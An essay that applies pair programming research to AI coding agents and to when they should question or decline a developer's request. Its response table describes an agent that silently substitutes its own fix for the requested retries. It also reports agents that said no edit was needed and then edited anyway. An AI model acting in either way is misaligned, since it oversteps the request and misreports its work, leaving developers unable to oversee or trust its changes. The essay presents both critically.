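# What pair programming research implies for AI coding partners that push back

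## What is pair programming, and what does it mean for an AI to push back?

In pair programming, two programmers work on the same task at the same computer. The partner controlling the keyboard at a given moment is the driver. The other, the navigator, watches, thinks and talks. Programmers have worked like this on and off for decades, and since the late 1990s researchers have measured how well it works and recorded what partners say to each other.

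Many programmers now also work with a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a program's files and runs commands to carry out a developer's request. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the share at 59%. When a developer's request is a bad idea, it matters whether the agent pushes back. Pushback is any response in which a partner, human or AI, questions, objects to or declines what the other wants.

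### A session at one desk

Chong and Hurlbutt's *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming* describes a typical session recorded in 2005 at a startup near San Francisco. Two programmers, whom the paper calls Anthony and Ben, share a workstation with two screens, two keyboards and two mice. Anthony is typing code to cut a piece out of a string of text, and he worries about the special case where a position comes out as zero. Ben suggests that adding one would always work, with no special handling. Anthony calls this sneaky, deletes what he had and types Ben's version.

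Then Anthony turns to face Ben. The program has to follow links without visiting any of them twice, and he asks whether one method should do all the checking or whether the check should come before it. Ben asks what he means. Ben also has doubts about the method's name, and when Anthony wonders how to test it, Ben suggests giving it a list with many links and counting the visits. Anthony starts typing again.

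Ben has changed the program without typing anything, partly by doubting what his partner was writing. The exchange is too mild to call an argument, as is most pushback between programmers.

In *All I Really Need to Know about Pair Programming*, Williams and Kessler (2000) advise partners to sit side by side where both can see the screen, and to slide the keyboard across instead of moving the chairs. They want partners to take turns typing even when one is far more experienced, because an observer who never types soon feels left out. They also warn that pairing is exhausting. Half of the pair programmers they surveyed thought it acceptable to work alone for 10% to 50% of the time.

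### Where the two roles come from

Chong and Hurlbutt trace pair programming back to the 1950s, but it became famous through Extreme Programming, a software development method that Kent Beck worked out with Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries in the 1990s. Teams were used to planning a whole system, then designing it, then building it, and they often discovered very late that the plan was wrong. Extreme Programming teams do a little planning, designing and building all the time.

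*Embracing Change with Extreme Programming* (Beck, 1999) includes the rule that two people at one screen, keyboard and mouse write all production code, meaning the code that customers will actually use. A programmer who has taken on a task finds a partner. The two list the tests that the finished code must pass, pick one, write it, and then change the program until it passes. If they see a way to make the design cleaner, they do so before going on to the next test. Beck connects the rule to the old wisdom that programmers cannot properly test their own work. Other methods hand the code to separate testers, while in Extreme Programming the second person is present as each line is written.

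In Beck's book *Extreme Programming Explained*, the partner with the keyboard thinks about the best way to write the code at hand, while the other thinks about whether the whole approach will work, which tests might still fail, and whether simplifying the system would make the problem disappear. Chong and Hurlbutt point out that Beck never calls the partners driver and navigator. They take those terms from Williams and Kessler's definition, which they consider the most widely cited. In that definition, the driver types or writes down a design, and the navigator's many jobs include watching the driver's work for tactical and strategic defects.

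A later book chapter, Williams's *Pair Programming*, distinguishes tactical defects from strategic ones. Tactical defects are slips such as typing errors or calls to the wrong method. A strategic defect means that the code won't do what it is meant to do, even if it is well written. Misspelling the name of his new method would have been a tactical defect in Anthony's program, while a design that let the program visit the same link twice would have been a strategic one. Williams expects the navigator to be better placed to notice strategic defects because the navigator is less absorbed in the details.

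In this account, criticism is a large part of the navigator's work. About 90% of the programmers in Williams and Kessler's survey said that the main role of the person not typing was continuous analysis and review. Williams and Kessler also warn that a partner who always agrees to avoid tension loses much of the benefit of pairing, and they recommend some healthy disagreement. Williams is blunter in her chapter, where she calls a quiet navigator a sign of a dysfunctional pair.

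This advice comes from people who were promoting the practice, and they described much of their evidence as anecdotal. It is doubtful as a description of how pairs actually work. Chong and Hurlbutt found almost no such division of labour beyond the typing itself, and Ververs, Lam and Prechelt (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of the Teacher and Student Roles*, build on earlier research that had found far more than two roles. Wray, in *How Pair Programming Really Works*, adds that programmers use the name for a wide variety of practices, so two people who disagree about pairing may have different things in mind. The vocabulary still comes from the textbook account, and its claim that a partner who never objects is not doing the job matters a good deal for AI partners.

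### What a coding agent does

The AI coding tools of the early 2020s mostly completed code. As the developer typed, a tool such as the original GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines, which the developer accepted or ignored. It was a simple proactive assistant, an AI tool that offers suggestions without waiting for a request. The developer still did the rest of the work, including running the program to check whether the accepted lines worked. Böckeler's conference talk *State of Play* (2026) describes the shift from this kind of autocomplete to autonomous agents.

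With an agent the typing changes hands. The documentation of one widely used agent, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a developer writes "fix the failing tests", the agent might

1. run the tests to see which ones fail,
2. read the error messages,
3. search for the files involved,
4. read those files,
5. edit them,
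6. run the tests again.

The agent chooses each step based on what it found in the previous one, and a single request can set off dozens of actions. The developer can stop the agent with a key press or type a correction, which the agent reads after the current action finishes.

The developer also approves the agent's actions, to varying degrees. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). But in recent versions, an interactive session normally starts in an automatic mode, where a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking anybody. In Anthropic's glossary, the developer can watch, redirect the agent or step away. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% reported watching the output and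 intervening when necessary. But 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access or a destructive command, without looking closely.

The share of code the agent writes varies even more. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have them logged. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. In 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. These developers are early adopters, so others may work differently.

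The agent is therefore usually the driver by the textbook definition, and the developer is a navigator who also gives the orders. Williams and Kessler gave the job of finding defects to the partner who wasn't typing. An agent that finds fault with a request is doing part of the navigator's job while it writes the code, and the human navigator may be away.

### Five ways to respond to a doubtful request

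Suppose an online shop's checkout page sometimes fails because the payment company is slow to answer. The developer tells the agent to resend any payment request that gets no answer within two seconds, up to three times.

This sounds reasonable but could be expensive, because the first request may have gone through even if no response arrives within two seconds. The second request would then charge the customer again. Programmers usually guard against this by attaching an identifier to each request so that the payment company can recognise a repeat, but the shop's code doesn't. The agent has read the code and can respond in at least five ways.

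| Response | What the agent does | What the developer reads | Pushback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent compliance | Adds the retries | The retries are in and the tests pass | No |
| Compliance with a stated objection | Adds the retries | The retries are in, but a slow answer could now charge a customer twice | Yes |
| Clarifying question | Waits before editing | Does the payment company ignore repeated requests? | Yes |
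| Declining | Leaves the code alone | No retries without an identifier, because customers could pay twice | Yes |
| Acting on its own view without saying so | Leaves out the retries and makes the page wait ten seconds | The checkout problem is fixed | No |

Silent compliance means carrying out a request without voicing a doubt that the partner had or should have had. The definition includes doubts the partner should have had because the developer usually cannot tell whether an agent noticed the danger and left it out of its report or missed it altogether, and the customer pays twice in both cases. Sycophancy is narrower. It is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or good work. Sycophancy can cause silent compliance, but so can lack of knowledge.

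An objection is a stated reason for thinking the other partner's request or belief is mistaken. It can accompany the work, as in the table's second row, or replace it. The difference matters a lot in the payment case, because a warning at the bottom of a long report does no good if the developer releases the code before reading it.

Clarifying questions are harder to classify. If the agent asks which of two files handles payments, it is only filling a gap in its instructions. If it asks whether the payment company ignores repeats, it is questioning the request itself, which is pushback even when phrased politely. Both kinds of question interrupt the developer, so an agent needs some way to choose which to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that uses checks on meaning and the results of running code to find the choices with real consequences, then uses the conversation so far to decide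 which of them the developer still needs to answer. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification in ordinary use. Developers seem to want them to ask more often, since 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Real responses often combine several rows of the table. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated developer repeatedly asked agents to refactor code that was already clean, meaning to improve its structure without changing what it does. The agent left the code unchanged in 454 of 3,000 turns. Of its responses in those turns, 83% contained an explicit refusal, 61% asked for a concrete goal, and 47% claimed that the code was already as good as it should be. Many combined two of these. In other turns, an agent announced that no edit was necessary and edited anyway,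 so it helps to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

That applies most to the last row. The longer wait may well be a better repair than the retries, but it is still not pushback, because the developer never gets a reason they can respond to. They go on believing that the program retries failed payments, and someone will eventually write code that relies on those retries. Unrequested changes are also a common annoyance, and 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they step in when an agent changes more than they asked for.

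Pushback can also be wrong. Perhaps the payment company already discards identical requests that arrive within a minute, and the developer knows this from last year's contract negotiations. The agent's warning is then a false alarm, an objection to a request or code that was sound. It results from an expertise gap, a difference between partners in skill or in knowledge of the system and the task. Such gaps can run in both directions at once, as when the agent knows more about retries in general and the developer knows more about this payment company.

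Some developers ask for objections in advance. Many keep a file of standing instructions for their agent, and *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a study of such rules, found some that encourage the agent to challenge requests, weigh trade-offs and point out ambiguity, often within set limits. One rule has the agent supply two to four suggested answers with every question. (Baumann and colleagues use the word "pushback" for the opposite direction, developers correcting or rejecting the agent's work. They count it in nearly half of all turns.)

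### When both partners are people

Research on pair programming is very useful for deciding how an agent should behave in the payment case, because programmers have long interrupted and corrected each other at shared keyboards. But it is hard to know which findings depend on both partners being human.

Some of the reasons Williams and Kessler give for pairing plainly depend on the partner being a person. Partners cut their phone calls short because somebody is waiting for them, and they keep to the team's agreed practices because somebody is watching. Both partners own everything, and neither may blame the other for a defect. It is hard to see what the rule against blame could mean for an AI agent. Being accountable means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and if a defect charges customers twice, the developer will have to explain it.

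Other reasons seem to require only a second look at the code. An agent can find a call to the wrong method, just as a colleague can, and it does not get tired.

Comparing human and AI partners is difficult when they do the same thing for different reasons. A human partner who always agrees is trying to avoid tension, and Williams and Kessler expect a pair to find its balance over some hours or days of working together. Jiang and colleagues trace a model's agreeableness to how developers train it, so a few days of working together will not change it.

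## Does a second programmer improve the work?

Researchers have usually tested pair programming by giving the same task to pairs and to people working alone. They compare duration (the time from start to finish), effort (the total working time of everyone involved, in person-hours), and quality, which they usually measure by counting how many tests the program passes or how many solutions are correct.

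A pair can finish a program sooner than one programmer but use more working time in total. Lui and Chan (2006), in *Pair programming productivity*, had programmers write a warehouse program alone or in pairs. Those working alone took 637 minutes on average and the pairs took 410, almost four hours less. But two people worked for those 410 minutes, so each pair used an average of 820 person-minutes, 29% more than a programmer working alone. To use no more working time than one person, a pair would have had to finish in about 319 minutes.

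### The early favourable results

In an experiment John Nosek published in 1998, fifteen experienced programmers had up to 45 minutes to write a script that checked a database for errors and emailed a warning if it found any. Five worked alone and ten worked in pairs. According to Lui and Chan, the pairs took 30.2 minutes on average and the individuals took 42.6. Two graders gave the pairs' scripts 5.6 points out of 6 for doing what they should, and the individuals' scripts 4.2.

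Those times mean that the pairs used 42% more person-minutes, although *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (Williams, Kessler and colleagues, 2000) gives 60% in its account of the experiment. The individuals' average is so close to the limit that some of them probably ran out of time, so the pairs' real lead may have been larger. On the other hand, one of the five pairs was unusual, and that can move an average a lot. *Acm On Collaborative Programming* (Klooster) quotes Nosek as saying that this pair's script was twice as efficient as scripts bought earlier.

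Williams and colleagues ran a longer experiment of their own at the University of Utah, where 13 advanced students worked alone and 28 worked in pairs on four assignments over six weeks. Both groups had a similar mix of strong and weak students. The pairs' programs passed 86% to 94% of the tests, compared with 70% to 78% for the individuals' programs. The pairs used 60% more person-hours on the first assignment, but the difference later fell to a minimum of 15%. Williams and colleagues think the partners needed the first assignment to get used to each other.

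The low figure of 15% comes from a study whose design favoured the pairs. All 28 paired students had expressed an interest in pair programming, and some of the 13 who worked alone had wanted to pair. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants chose pairing for themselves. The students recorded their own hours and, according to Lui and Chan, worked at home, where nobody could check whether partners stayed together or divided up the assignment. Two of the study's four authors had helped to create Extreme Programming.

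Nawrocki and Wojciechowski got a much worse result for pairs in 2001. Their five student pairs took about as long as their five individuals on each of the first three small programs, so the pairs used about twice the person-hours. Everyone had to correct each program until it passed every test, so the pairs could not make up for the extra hours with a better final product.

### An experiment with 295 consultants

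For *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 professional Java consultants for one day each. Ninety-nine worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. The consultants first did a test task to measure their skill, then made four changes to a small program that runs a coffee machine.

The program came in two versions. In the simple one, a central part contains most of the logic, so a programmer can follow it in one place. In the complex one, the logic is spread across many small parts. Some experts consider this the better design, but a programmer has to jump from part to part to follow it.

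Overall, the pairs finished 8% sooner and got 7% more solutions right. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance. The pairs also used 84% more effort, and that difference was significant.

The results behind the averages vary a lot. *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design* (Arisholm, 2008) breaks them down by seniority and by version of the program. Each figure is the pairs' result relative to individuals of the same seniority.

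| Programmers | System | Duration | Effort | Correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Simple | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| All | Complex | +6% | +112% | +48% |
| Juniors | Both | +5% | +111% | +73% |
| Juniors | Simple | +4% | +109% | +32% |
| Juniors | Complex | +6% | +112% | +149% |
| Intermediates | Both | −28% | +43% | +4% |
| Intermediates | Simple | −39% | +22% | −29% |
| Intermediates | Complex | −16% | +68% | +92% |
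| Seniors | Both | −9% | +83% | −8% |
| Seniors | Simple | −23% | +55% | −13% |
| Seniors | Complex | +8% | +115% | −2% |

The 149% increase is so large because juniors did so badly alone. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) reports that juniors working alone got 34% of solutions right on the complex system, against 41% for intermediates and 81% for seniors. Junior pairs therefore reached roughly 85%, and intermediate and senior pairs both reached about 79%. Pairing nearly erased the effect of seniority on the complex system, but it didn't improve the results of seniors, who already got most solutions right alone.

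On the simple system, intermediates and seniors finished much sooner in pairs but got fewer solutions right. The overall drop in correctness on that system was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. Still, there is no sign that having a second person to catch mistakes helped these pairs.

Only 15 juniors worked alone on the complex system, and the 25 junior pairs were split between both systems, so the most striking number in the table probably comes from about a dozen pairs. The individuals took part in 2001 and 2002, and the pairs in 2004 and 2005. Arisholm used the test task to adjust for differences in skill, but consultants hired three years apart could differ in other ways.

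According to *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill* (2021), 93 of the 98 pairs were also new to pair programming. Arisholm and colleagues think pairs might do better on larger, more complex tasks and with more time together.

### Practice at pairing and familiarity with the task

*Effects of Pair Programming at the Development Team Level* (Vanhanen and Lassenius, 2005) gives some idea of how much extra effort inexperience causes. Teams of four students each spent 400 hours building an online casino. The pairing teams used 107% more effort than the teams whose members worked alone on the first four features, but 5% less on the next six. The comparison included only two teams of each kind, because Vanhanen and Lassenius left out a third pairing team that gave up on pairing halfway through.

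When the pairing teams considered their code finished, it had 8% fewer defects per feature than the other teams' code. But the pairing teams then found fewer of their remaining defects in testing and delivered systems with ten defects, while the other teams' systems had four defects and far more features. Vanhanen and Lassenius suspect that the pairs relied too much on the checking they had done while programming. A developer whose coding agent sometimes objects could similarly take a lack of objections as a sign that the code is fine.

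Pairs' effort relative to individuals' grows as programmers become familiar with the task, even if practice at pairing reduces it. In Lui and Chan's experiment, eight pairs and eight individuals, matched on an aptitude test, wrote the warehouse program from scratch four times. Every version had to pass the same 50 tests, which kept quality roughly constant. The pairs spent 29% more effort than the individuals in the first round, then 57%, 69% and 91% more in the next three. By the fourth round, they finished only about ten minutes sooner than the individuals.

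Lui and Chan conclude that novice pairs gain more over novices working alone than expert pairs gain over experts working alone. Their experts, however, were the same people after writing the same program several times. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a partner saves more time on an unfamiliar problem, but not a claim about seniority. Arisholm's junior pairs gained in correctness but were no faster. Results also varied widely within the first round, where the extra effort ranged from 6% in one group to 67% in another.

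In the casino project, Vanhanen and Lassenius found no correlation between a feature's difficulty and the extra effort the pairs needed.

### Combining the experiments

In their meta-analysis, *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, Dybå, Arisholm and colleagues (2007) combined the results of several studies and concluded that whether pairing helps "depends" on the programmers' expertise and the complexity of the work. They found pairs better at getting highly complex tasks right, and possibly faster on simple ones. They acknowledge that the evidence on how complexity and experience interact comes chiefly from one large study. Several of the same researchers ran the experiment with the consultants, so the two papers are hardly independent.

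They concluded that, roughly, pairing saves less time as expertise and complexity increase, but improves correctness more as complexity increases. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025), which compares human pairs with developers using AI, summarises this as a benefit that declines with expertise and complexity, which is wrong about how complexity affects correctness.

Hannay and colleagues combined 18 experiments, including those by Nosek, Williams and Arisholm. Because the experiments measured different things, they converted each result into an effect size:

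effect size = (average for pairs − average for individuals) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around the average. Hannay and colleagues also apply a slight correction for small samples. If individuals pass an average of 70 out of 100 tests, with a standard deviation of 20, an effect size of 0.33 would mean that pairs pass about 77 on average.

That is their estimate for quality, which they call small. For duration they found a medium benefit of 0.54. For effort the estimate was −0.52, meaning that pairs used more. This estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference, mainly because of two studies in which the teams without pairs also spent time on formal code inspections. Without those two studies, it is −0.85 and clearly different from zero.

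There were also signs of publication bias. Small experiments with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the published ones overstate the benefit. Hannay and colleagues used a method called trim and fill, which adds imaginary missing studies until the small studies spread evenly around the average. One version of the method added six studies on quality and cut the effect from 0.33 to 0.07, or from 77 tests to about 71 in the example above. Another version added none and left the estimate unchanged. Small studies can also differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias, such as using different tasks, so 0.07 is better treated as a reason to doubt the original estimate than as a correction of it.

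The experiments may not have measured the same kind of quality. Oručević (2009) examined 15 of them in *Quality definitions and measurements in software engineering experiments on pair programming* and found that definitions and measures of quality varied greatly. Advocates of pairing relied more on subjective measures than neutral researchers did.

Ververs and colleagues still used Hannay's meta-analysis to summarise the evidence in 2025. Estimates of the extra effort vary too widely, from 15% to 100%, to support a simple conclusion. I think a second programmer usually adds many hours of work, and the best evidence of improvement comes from tasks that people would often have got wrong alone.

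### Disagreement is only one possible cause

These experiments don't show whether pairs did better because the partners objected to each other's ideas. They compare pairs with individuals, which differ in many ways, including that two people know more than one. In the Utah experiment, the instructor noticed that students working alone asked two or three times as many technical questions and got little done while waiting for answers. One paired student told Williams and colleagues about concentrating hard at the keyboard to show a partner good work. Both effects could occur in a pair that never disagreed.

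Talking may also help by itself. Hannay and colleagues cite research in which people solved problems better when they explained their reasoning aloud, and suggest that junior pairs may have benefited in this way. A programmer who explains a plan to a colleague may notice a flaw in it before the colleague responds.

*Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?* reports a laboratory experiment that addresses the question a little more directly. Some students worked in pairs and others alone, and the researchers then randomly grouped the students who had worked alone into nominal pairs for comparison. The real pairs did better than the weaker member of a nominal pair and about as well as the stronger one, on both easy and hard tasks. This could be because the partners argued and the better idea usually won, but the result would look the same if the weaker partner had let the stronger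 one do the work.

Lui and Chan discouraged disagreement by suggesting that the person controlling the keyboard settle any conflict, and the participants understood that disputes would slow them down. Their figures therefore come from fairly compliant pairs.

A researcher could measure how much objections help by comparing pairs who object freely with pairs in which one partner answers questions but never objects. People would find it hard to go a day without objecting. The comparison is much easier to set up with an AI partner, because the researcher can change its instructions while keeping the model and the task the same.

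### The cost of a partner that is software

Most of the extra cost in these experiments is the second person's working time. A coding agent replaces that cost with a usage fee. If a developer and an agent needed the same 410 minutes for the warehouse program as a human pair, the job would take 410 person-minutes instead of 820. The developer would break even at 637 minutes, less the working time the fee would buy, whereas a human pair breaks even at 319. An agent can therefore be worth using even when it helps much less than a human partner would.

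But the developer's own time still counts, including the time spent writing instructions, reading the agent's code and correcting it. If the agent writes the warehouse program in 20 minutes and the developer then needs six hours to understand and repair it, the 20 minutes are a poor measure of the total work. In a human pair, the navigator checks the code while the driver types, so the 820 person-minutes already include a good deal of review. With an agent, much of the review comes afterwards, and the developer can skip it, which makes the job seem shorter until somebody has to fix the defects.

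Good review may not require a partner to be present throughout. Vanhanen and Lassenius describe an experiment by Matthias Müller with 27 experienced students, in which working alone and then reviewing the code produced the same quality as pairing at slightly lower cost. An agent that checks finished code might therefore provide some of the benefit without taking part in the whole session, provided its reviews are good enough.

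Objections also take less developer time when they come from an agent. Two programmers who argue about a design for six minutes use twelve person-minutes, while a developer who spends six minutes on an agent's objection uses six. If the objection is a false alarm, the developer still loses those six minutes, even though the agent was supposed to save them time.

The consultants' results suggest that this time would be best spent where a developer is likely to be wrong, as the juniors were on two-thirds of the complex tasks. But those developers may also need the longest to work out whether the agent's objection is right.

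## Do drivers and navigators really do different jobs?

When researchers recorded professional programmers at work, they found both partners doing the jobs that textbooks divide between driver and navigator. In the textbook account, the driver thinks about the next few lines of code while the navigator checks those lines and thinks about the whole design. If real pairs worked like this, it would be easy to copy the arrangement with AI by having one partner write and the other only review or plan.

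### Forty hours with two teams

Chong and Hurlbutt found no consistent division of labour between driver and navigator apart from the typing. They observed about 40 hours of pairing at two startups between May and September 2005. On each visit they sat behind one pair for one and a half to three hours, took notes and recorded the dialogue when they could.

In Anthony and Ben's session, for example, Ben, the navigator, dealt with a small detail, the special case for zero. Anthony, the driver, then raised the strategic question of how to avoid visiting a link twice. Chong and Hurlbutt had expected navigators to start most strategic discussions, but among partners with similar expertise, drivers started them about as often as navigators did.

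One reason drivers and navigators do similar work is that programmers type in short bursts. When both partners knew exactly what to write, one typed and the other commented, as in the textbook description. When they had to design something, understand old code or find a bug, they stopped typing and worked it out together. Conversation also kept them on the same subject, because a partner has to think about the design to answer a question about it.

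Another pair on the same team, Casey and Dale, swapped control three times in two and a half minutes. Casey was typing when Dale asked to show something, took the mouse and proposed setting up a value separately in each test. Casey thought this was fair but objected that nine places used the value. Dale asked where, Casey named the tests, and Dale scrolled through the file and agreed to leave the value where it was. Dale's proposal was about the structure of the tests, and Casey's objection depended on knowing what was in them.

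The programmers on both teams sincerely described their work in terms of drivers and navigators, even though they didn't work that way. The programmers in Williams and Kessler's survey who named review as the navigator's main job may also have been repeating the usual description of pairing.

### What partners talk about

Chong and Hurlbutt's paper relies heavily on excerpts. *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, by Bryant, Romero and du Boulay, adds a quantitative analysis of 24 one-hour sessions at four companies. All the programmers had paired commercially for at least six months. The researchers split the transcripts into 14,886 sentences and gave each one a single code for its level of abstraction, from the characters on the screen up to the world outside the computer.

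| Code | What the sentence is about | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | Spelling or grammar of the program | Reading out a name letter by letter |
| Detail | A single operation or variable | "That's not actually part of the array that we want" |
| Program | Blocks of code, tests, overall structure | Writing some tests in the same way as earlier ones |
| Bridge | A link between the program and the real world | "How can the feed come in earlier than the trade?" |
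| Real world | The problem the program is meant to solve | A phone user who wanders off and has a bath |
| Vague | Anything else, or impossible to tell | "Oh, yeah, I see, that bit at the top" |

Bryant and colleagues used the codes to test two textbook descriptions of the navigator. If the navigator is a "reviewer" who catches slips as the driver types, the navigator should talk about syntax more than the driver does. If the navigator is a "foreman" who watches the overall design while the driver writes the details, the navigator should talk more than the driver at higher levels of abstraction.

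Neither pattern appeared. A partner's role had no significant effect on how much they said at any level. Sessions averaged 620 sentences, only 14 of which (about 2%) were about syntax. Drivers spoke 47% of those and navigators 53%. Both partners talked most about blocks of the program.

The counts have large gaps, however. On average, 57% of the sentences in a session were vague. In a sample of four sessions, most of the vague sentences had nothing to do with levels of abstraction ("I'm completely lost"), but 22% referred to something whose level was unclear from the transcript. If that sample is typical, about an eighth of all the talk was about the work but was left out of the comparison. That is about six times the amount of talk about syntax, so it could contain a difference between the roles that the counts don't show.

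The study also uses talk as a measure of thought, but a navigator may worry about the design for ten minutes and say nothing. Bryant and colleagues acknowledge that their result could mean only that two people find it hard to hold a conversation at different levels of abstraction.

The codes also don't separate objections from other remarks. The table's sentence about the array is an objection, but a suggestion to use the array would get the same code. Navigators may therefore have objected more often than drivers without the codes showing it. The study only gives reason to doubt that drivers and navigators objected to different kinds of things.

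Bryant and colleagues propose that a pair works as a "tag team". The driver has to think about the customer's problem, the structure of the program and the team's conventions while typing syntactically correct code. When this becomes too much, the navigator can take over, but only if the navigator has kept up. They suggest that all the talk about blocks of code may keep the navigator up to date, though they didn't test this.

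Navigators still affect the work a good deal. In *What use is a backseat driver?*, Jones and Fleming (2013) watched seven student pairs fix bugs. The navigators offered many ideas, and the pairs acted on the vast majority without discussing them.

Salinger, Zieris and Prechelt (2013), in *Liberating Pair Programming Research from the Oppressive Driver/Observer Regime*, complained that most research still took the classical roles for granted. They defined a role more flexibly, as a set of things that an observer can see a partner doing, together with the partner's reason for doing them. Ververs and colleagues use this definition, under which a role need not depend on who is typing. They also borrow Zieris's idea of togetherness, which is how fully partners understand what each other is doing and why. Anthony and Ben had a lot of it. Later in their session, when Ben began to say that a check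 was unnecessary, Anthony agreed and deleted a line before Ben had finished the sentence.

### Keeping a keyboard within reach

Partners can take over from each other only if it is easy to switch control. For *Collaboration in Pair Programming* (2011), Plonka, Segal and colleagues filmed 21 sessions, about 37 hours in all, at four companies in Germany and recorded the screen at the same time. They counted a programmer as driving only while that person was using the keyboard or mouse.

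Nobody was driving for a third of the average session. Sometimes the partners were waiting for the computer, but they also spent much of this time explaining things to each other or sketching on paper. They split the driving roughly evenly, with each partner doing between 40% and 60% of it, in only 7 of the 21 sessions.

Control still changed hands almost 16 times an hour on average. One pair never switched, and two switched more than 40 times an hour. The navigator started 82% of the switches, usually by reaching for the mouse or keyboard without a word. Some takeovers lasted only long enough to point at something on the screen. The drivers rarely refused and didn't stop to explain what they had been doing, so the navigators must have been following closely. Plonka and colleagues therefore treat frequent switching as a possible sign that both partners are engaged, but they warn that partners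 who seldom switch may be just as attentive.

Towards the end of Chong and Hurlbutt's visits to Team A, where Anthony, Casey and Dale worked, a new colleague persuaded the team to try one keyboard per pair instead of two. This became a small, unplanned test of what happens when it is harder to take control. A programmer called Evan told the researchers that with his own keyboard he was always thinking about what to type and when to jump in. He said that without one, he drank his coffee and left the work to his partner. The partners without keyboards seemed more easily distracted, and most pairs soon went back to two keyboards.

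This evidence is thin because the trial was short, the researchers saw only a few pairs during it, and Evan was laughing when he told them about the coffee. Seventeen of the pairs that Plonka and colleagues filmed also shared a single keyboard and mouse, so pairs can switch often without a second set. It may be enough that the partner expects to take over soon.

In the other team Chong and Hurlbutt studied, pairs worked at one partner's desk with one keyboard and that partner's own settings, so the other partner had little reason to expect a turn at the keyboard. A programmer called Finn said he couldn't type on a colleague's machine because they used different text editors. These pairs rarely switched who was typing and seemed to find it harder to stay involved, although large differences in expertise on the team may also have contributed.

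Plonka, Sharp and Van der Linden (2012), in *Disengagement in pair programming*, examined when partners stop paying attention. They found five causes:

- interruptions,
- the way the partners divide the work,
- very simple tasks,
- time pressure,
- social pressure on people who are new to pairing.

Sometimes the partners agreed that one would sit out for a while to speed things up. In other sessions, a partner "dropped out" and could no longer follow or contribute to the work. Pairs in similar circumstances stayed engaged when they encouraged the novice to drive, talked through what they were doing, gave each other feedback, and asked for clarification.

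### Giving an AI a fixed role

A team that sets up an AI to review finished changes, or only to discuss plans, is copying the textbook navigator. The recordings suggest that this could weaken the AI's objections. To object to the payment retries, for example, an agent has to notice that the code sends no identifier and realise that a customer could pay twice. Bryant and colleagues would probably classify this objection as a bridge between the program and the real world. An AI reviewer that sees only the new lines may find nothing wrong, and an AI planner that has never read the payment code can't know that the identifier is missing.

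Ben and Casey likewise made useful objections because they had followed the work at every level. But these are only a few episodes, and neither Chong and Hurlbutt nor Bryant and colleagues measured whose objections were right. A reviewer who comes in late may also notice things that the partners have got used to. In Müller's experiment, later review was as good for quality as pairing.

Researchers who study AI partners have kept the old role names but don't always mean the same thing by them. In *No Two Developers Think Alike* (2026), developers use GitHub Copilot in "Navigator mode" when they ask it to find something, such as the code that draws a red box. Williams and Kessler's navigator, by contrast, watches the driver work. The developers in the study often combined Navigator mode with other modes in the same task, so the AI's role could change from one request to the next. *Human-Human-AI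 Triadic Programming* (2026) adds an AI to a pair of people, either as one shared partner or as a personal one for each. The two people still follow the textbook rule that only one of them edits at a time.

In *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization*, Valovy (2025) matched programmers to roles by personality, including three ways of working with AI called Co-Pilot, Co-Navigator and Agent. Matched roles increased professionals' intrinsic motivation, the wish to do the work for its own sake, by an average of 23%. This helps keep people interested, but they might also enjoy working with a partner who never finds fault.

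Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, tested fixed roles more directly, in 20 experiments with 737 people. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal as an SVG, an image format in which code describes the shapes. An instructor looked at the picture and the latest drawing and said what to change, and GPT-5 wrote the code. In the next round, a selector compared the new drawing with the previous one and kept the better one. After up to 15 rounds, other people rated how closely the drawings resembled the original picture. The table gives approximate average ratings for the last rounds, with higher ratings being better.

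| Instructor | Human selector | AI selector | No selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| AI | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

People were much better instructors than the AI. They wrote about 18 words at a time, mostly about what needed to change, while the AI wrote about 755 words describing the animal. Limiting the AI to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help.

The selectors' results are more relevant to pushback. When a human gave the instructions, the AI selected about as well as a person, and the drawings were clearly better than with no selector. But when an AI gave the instructions, the AI selector made almost no difference. The AI selector accepted 38% of the new drawings made from human instructions, while human selectors accepted 66%, but this strictness didn't make the final drawings worse.

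So a fixed role can work well for an AI, at least when the reviewer can see everything that matters at a glance. The selector had the target picture and both drawings, and didn't need to know how anyone had arrived at the drawings. Developers rarely have a correct answer to compare their code with. The selector also never had to give a reason or persuade anybody. The weak results for AI instructors may already be out of date, since Claude Opus 4.5 roughly halved the gap with people in the same study, and much stronger models now exist.

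### Can a developer who rarely types judge an objection?

A coding agent can remain the driver for a whole session, as agents often did in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected. The developer can still step in, but has much less reason to expect to take over than Evan, who had his own keyboard. This matters for pushback because somebody has to decide whether the agent's objection is right.

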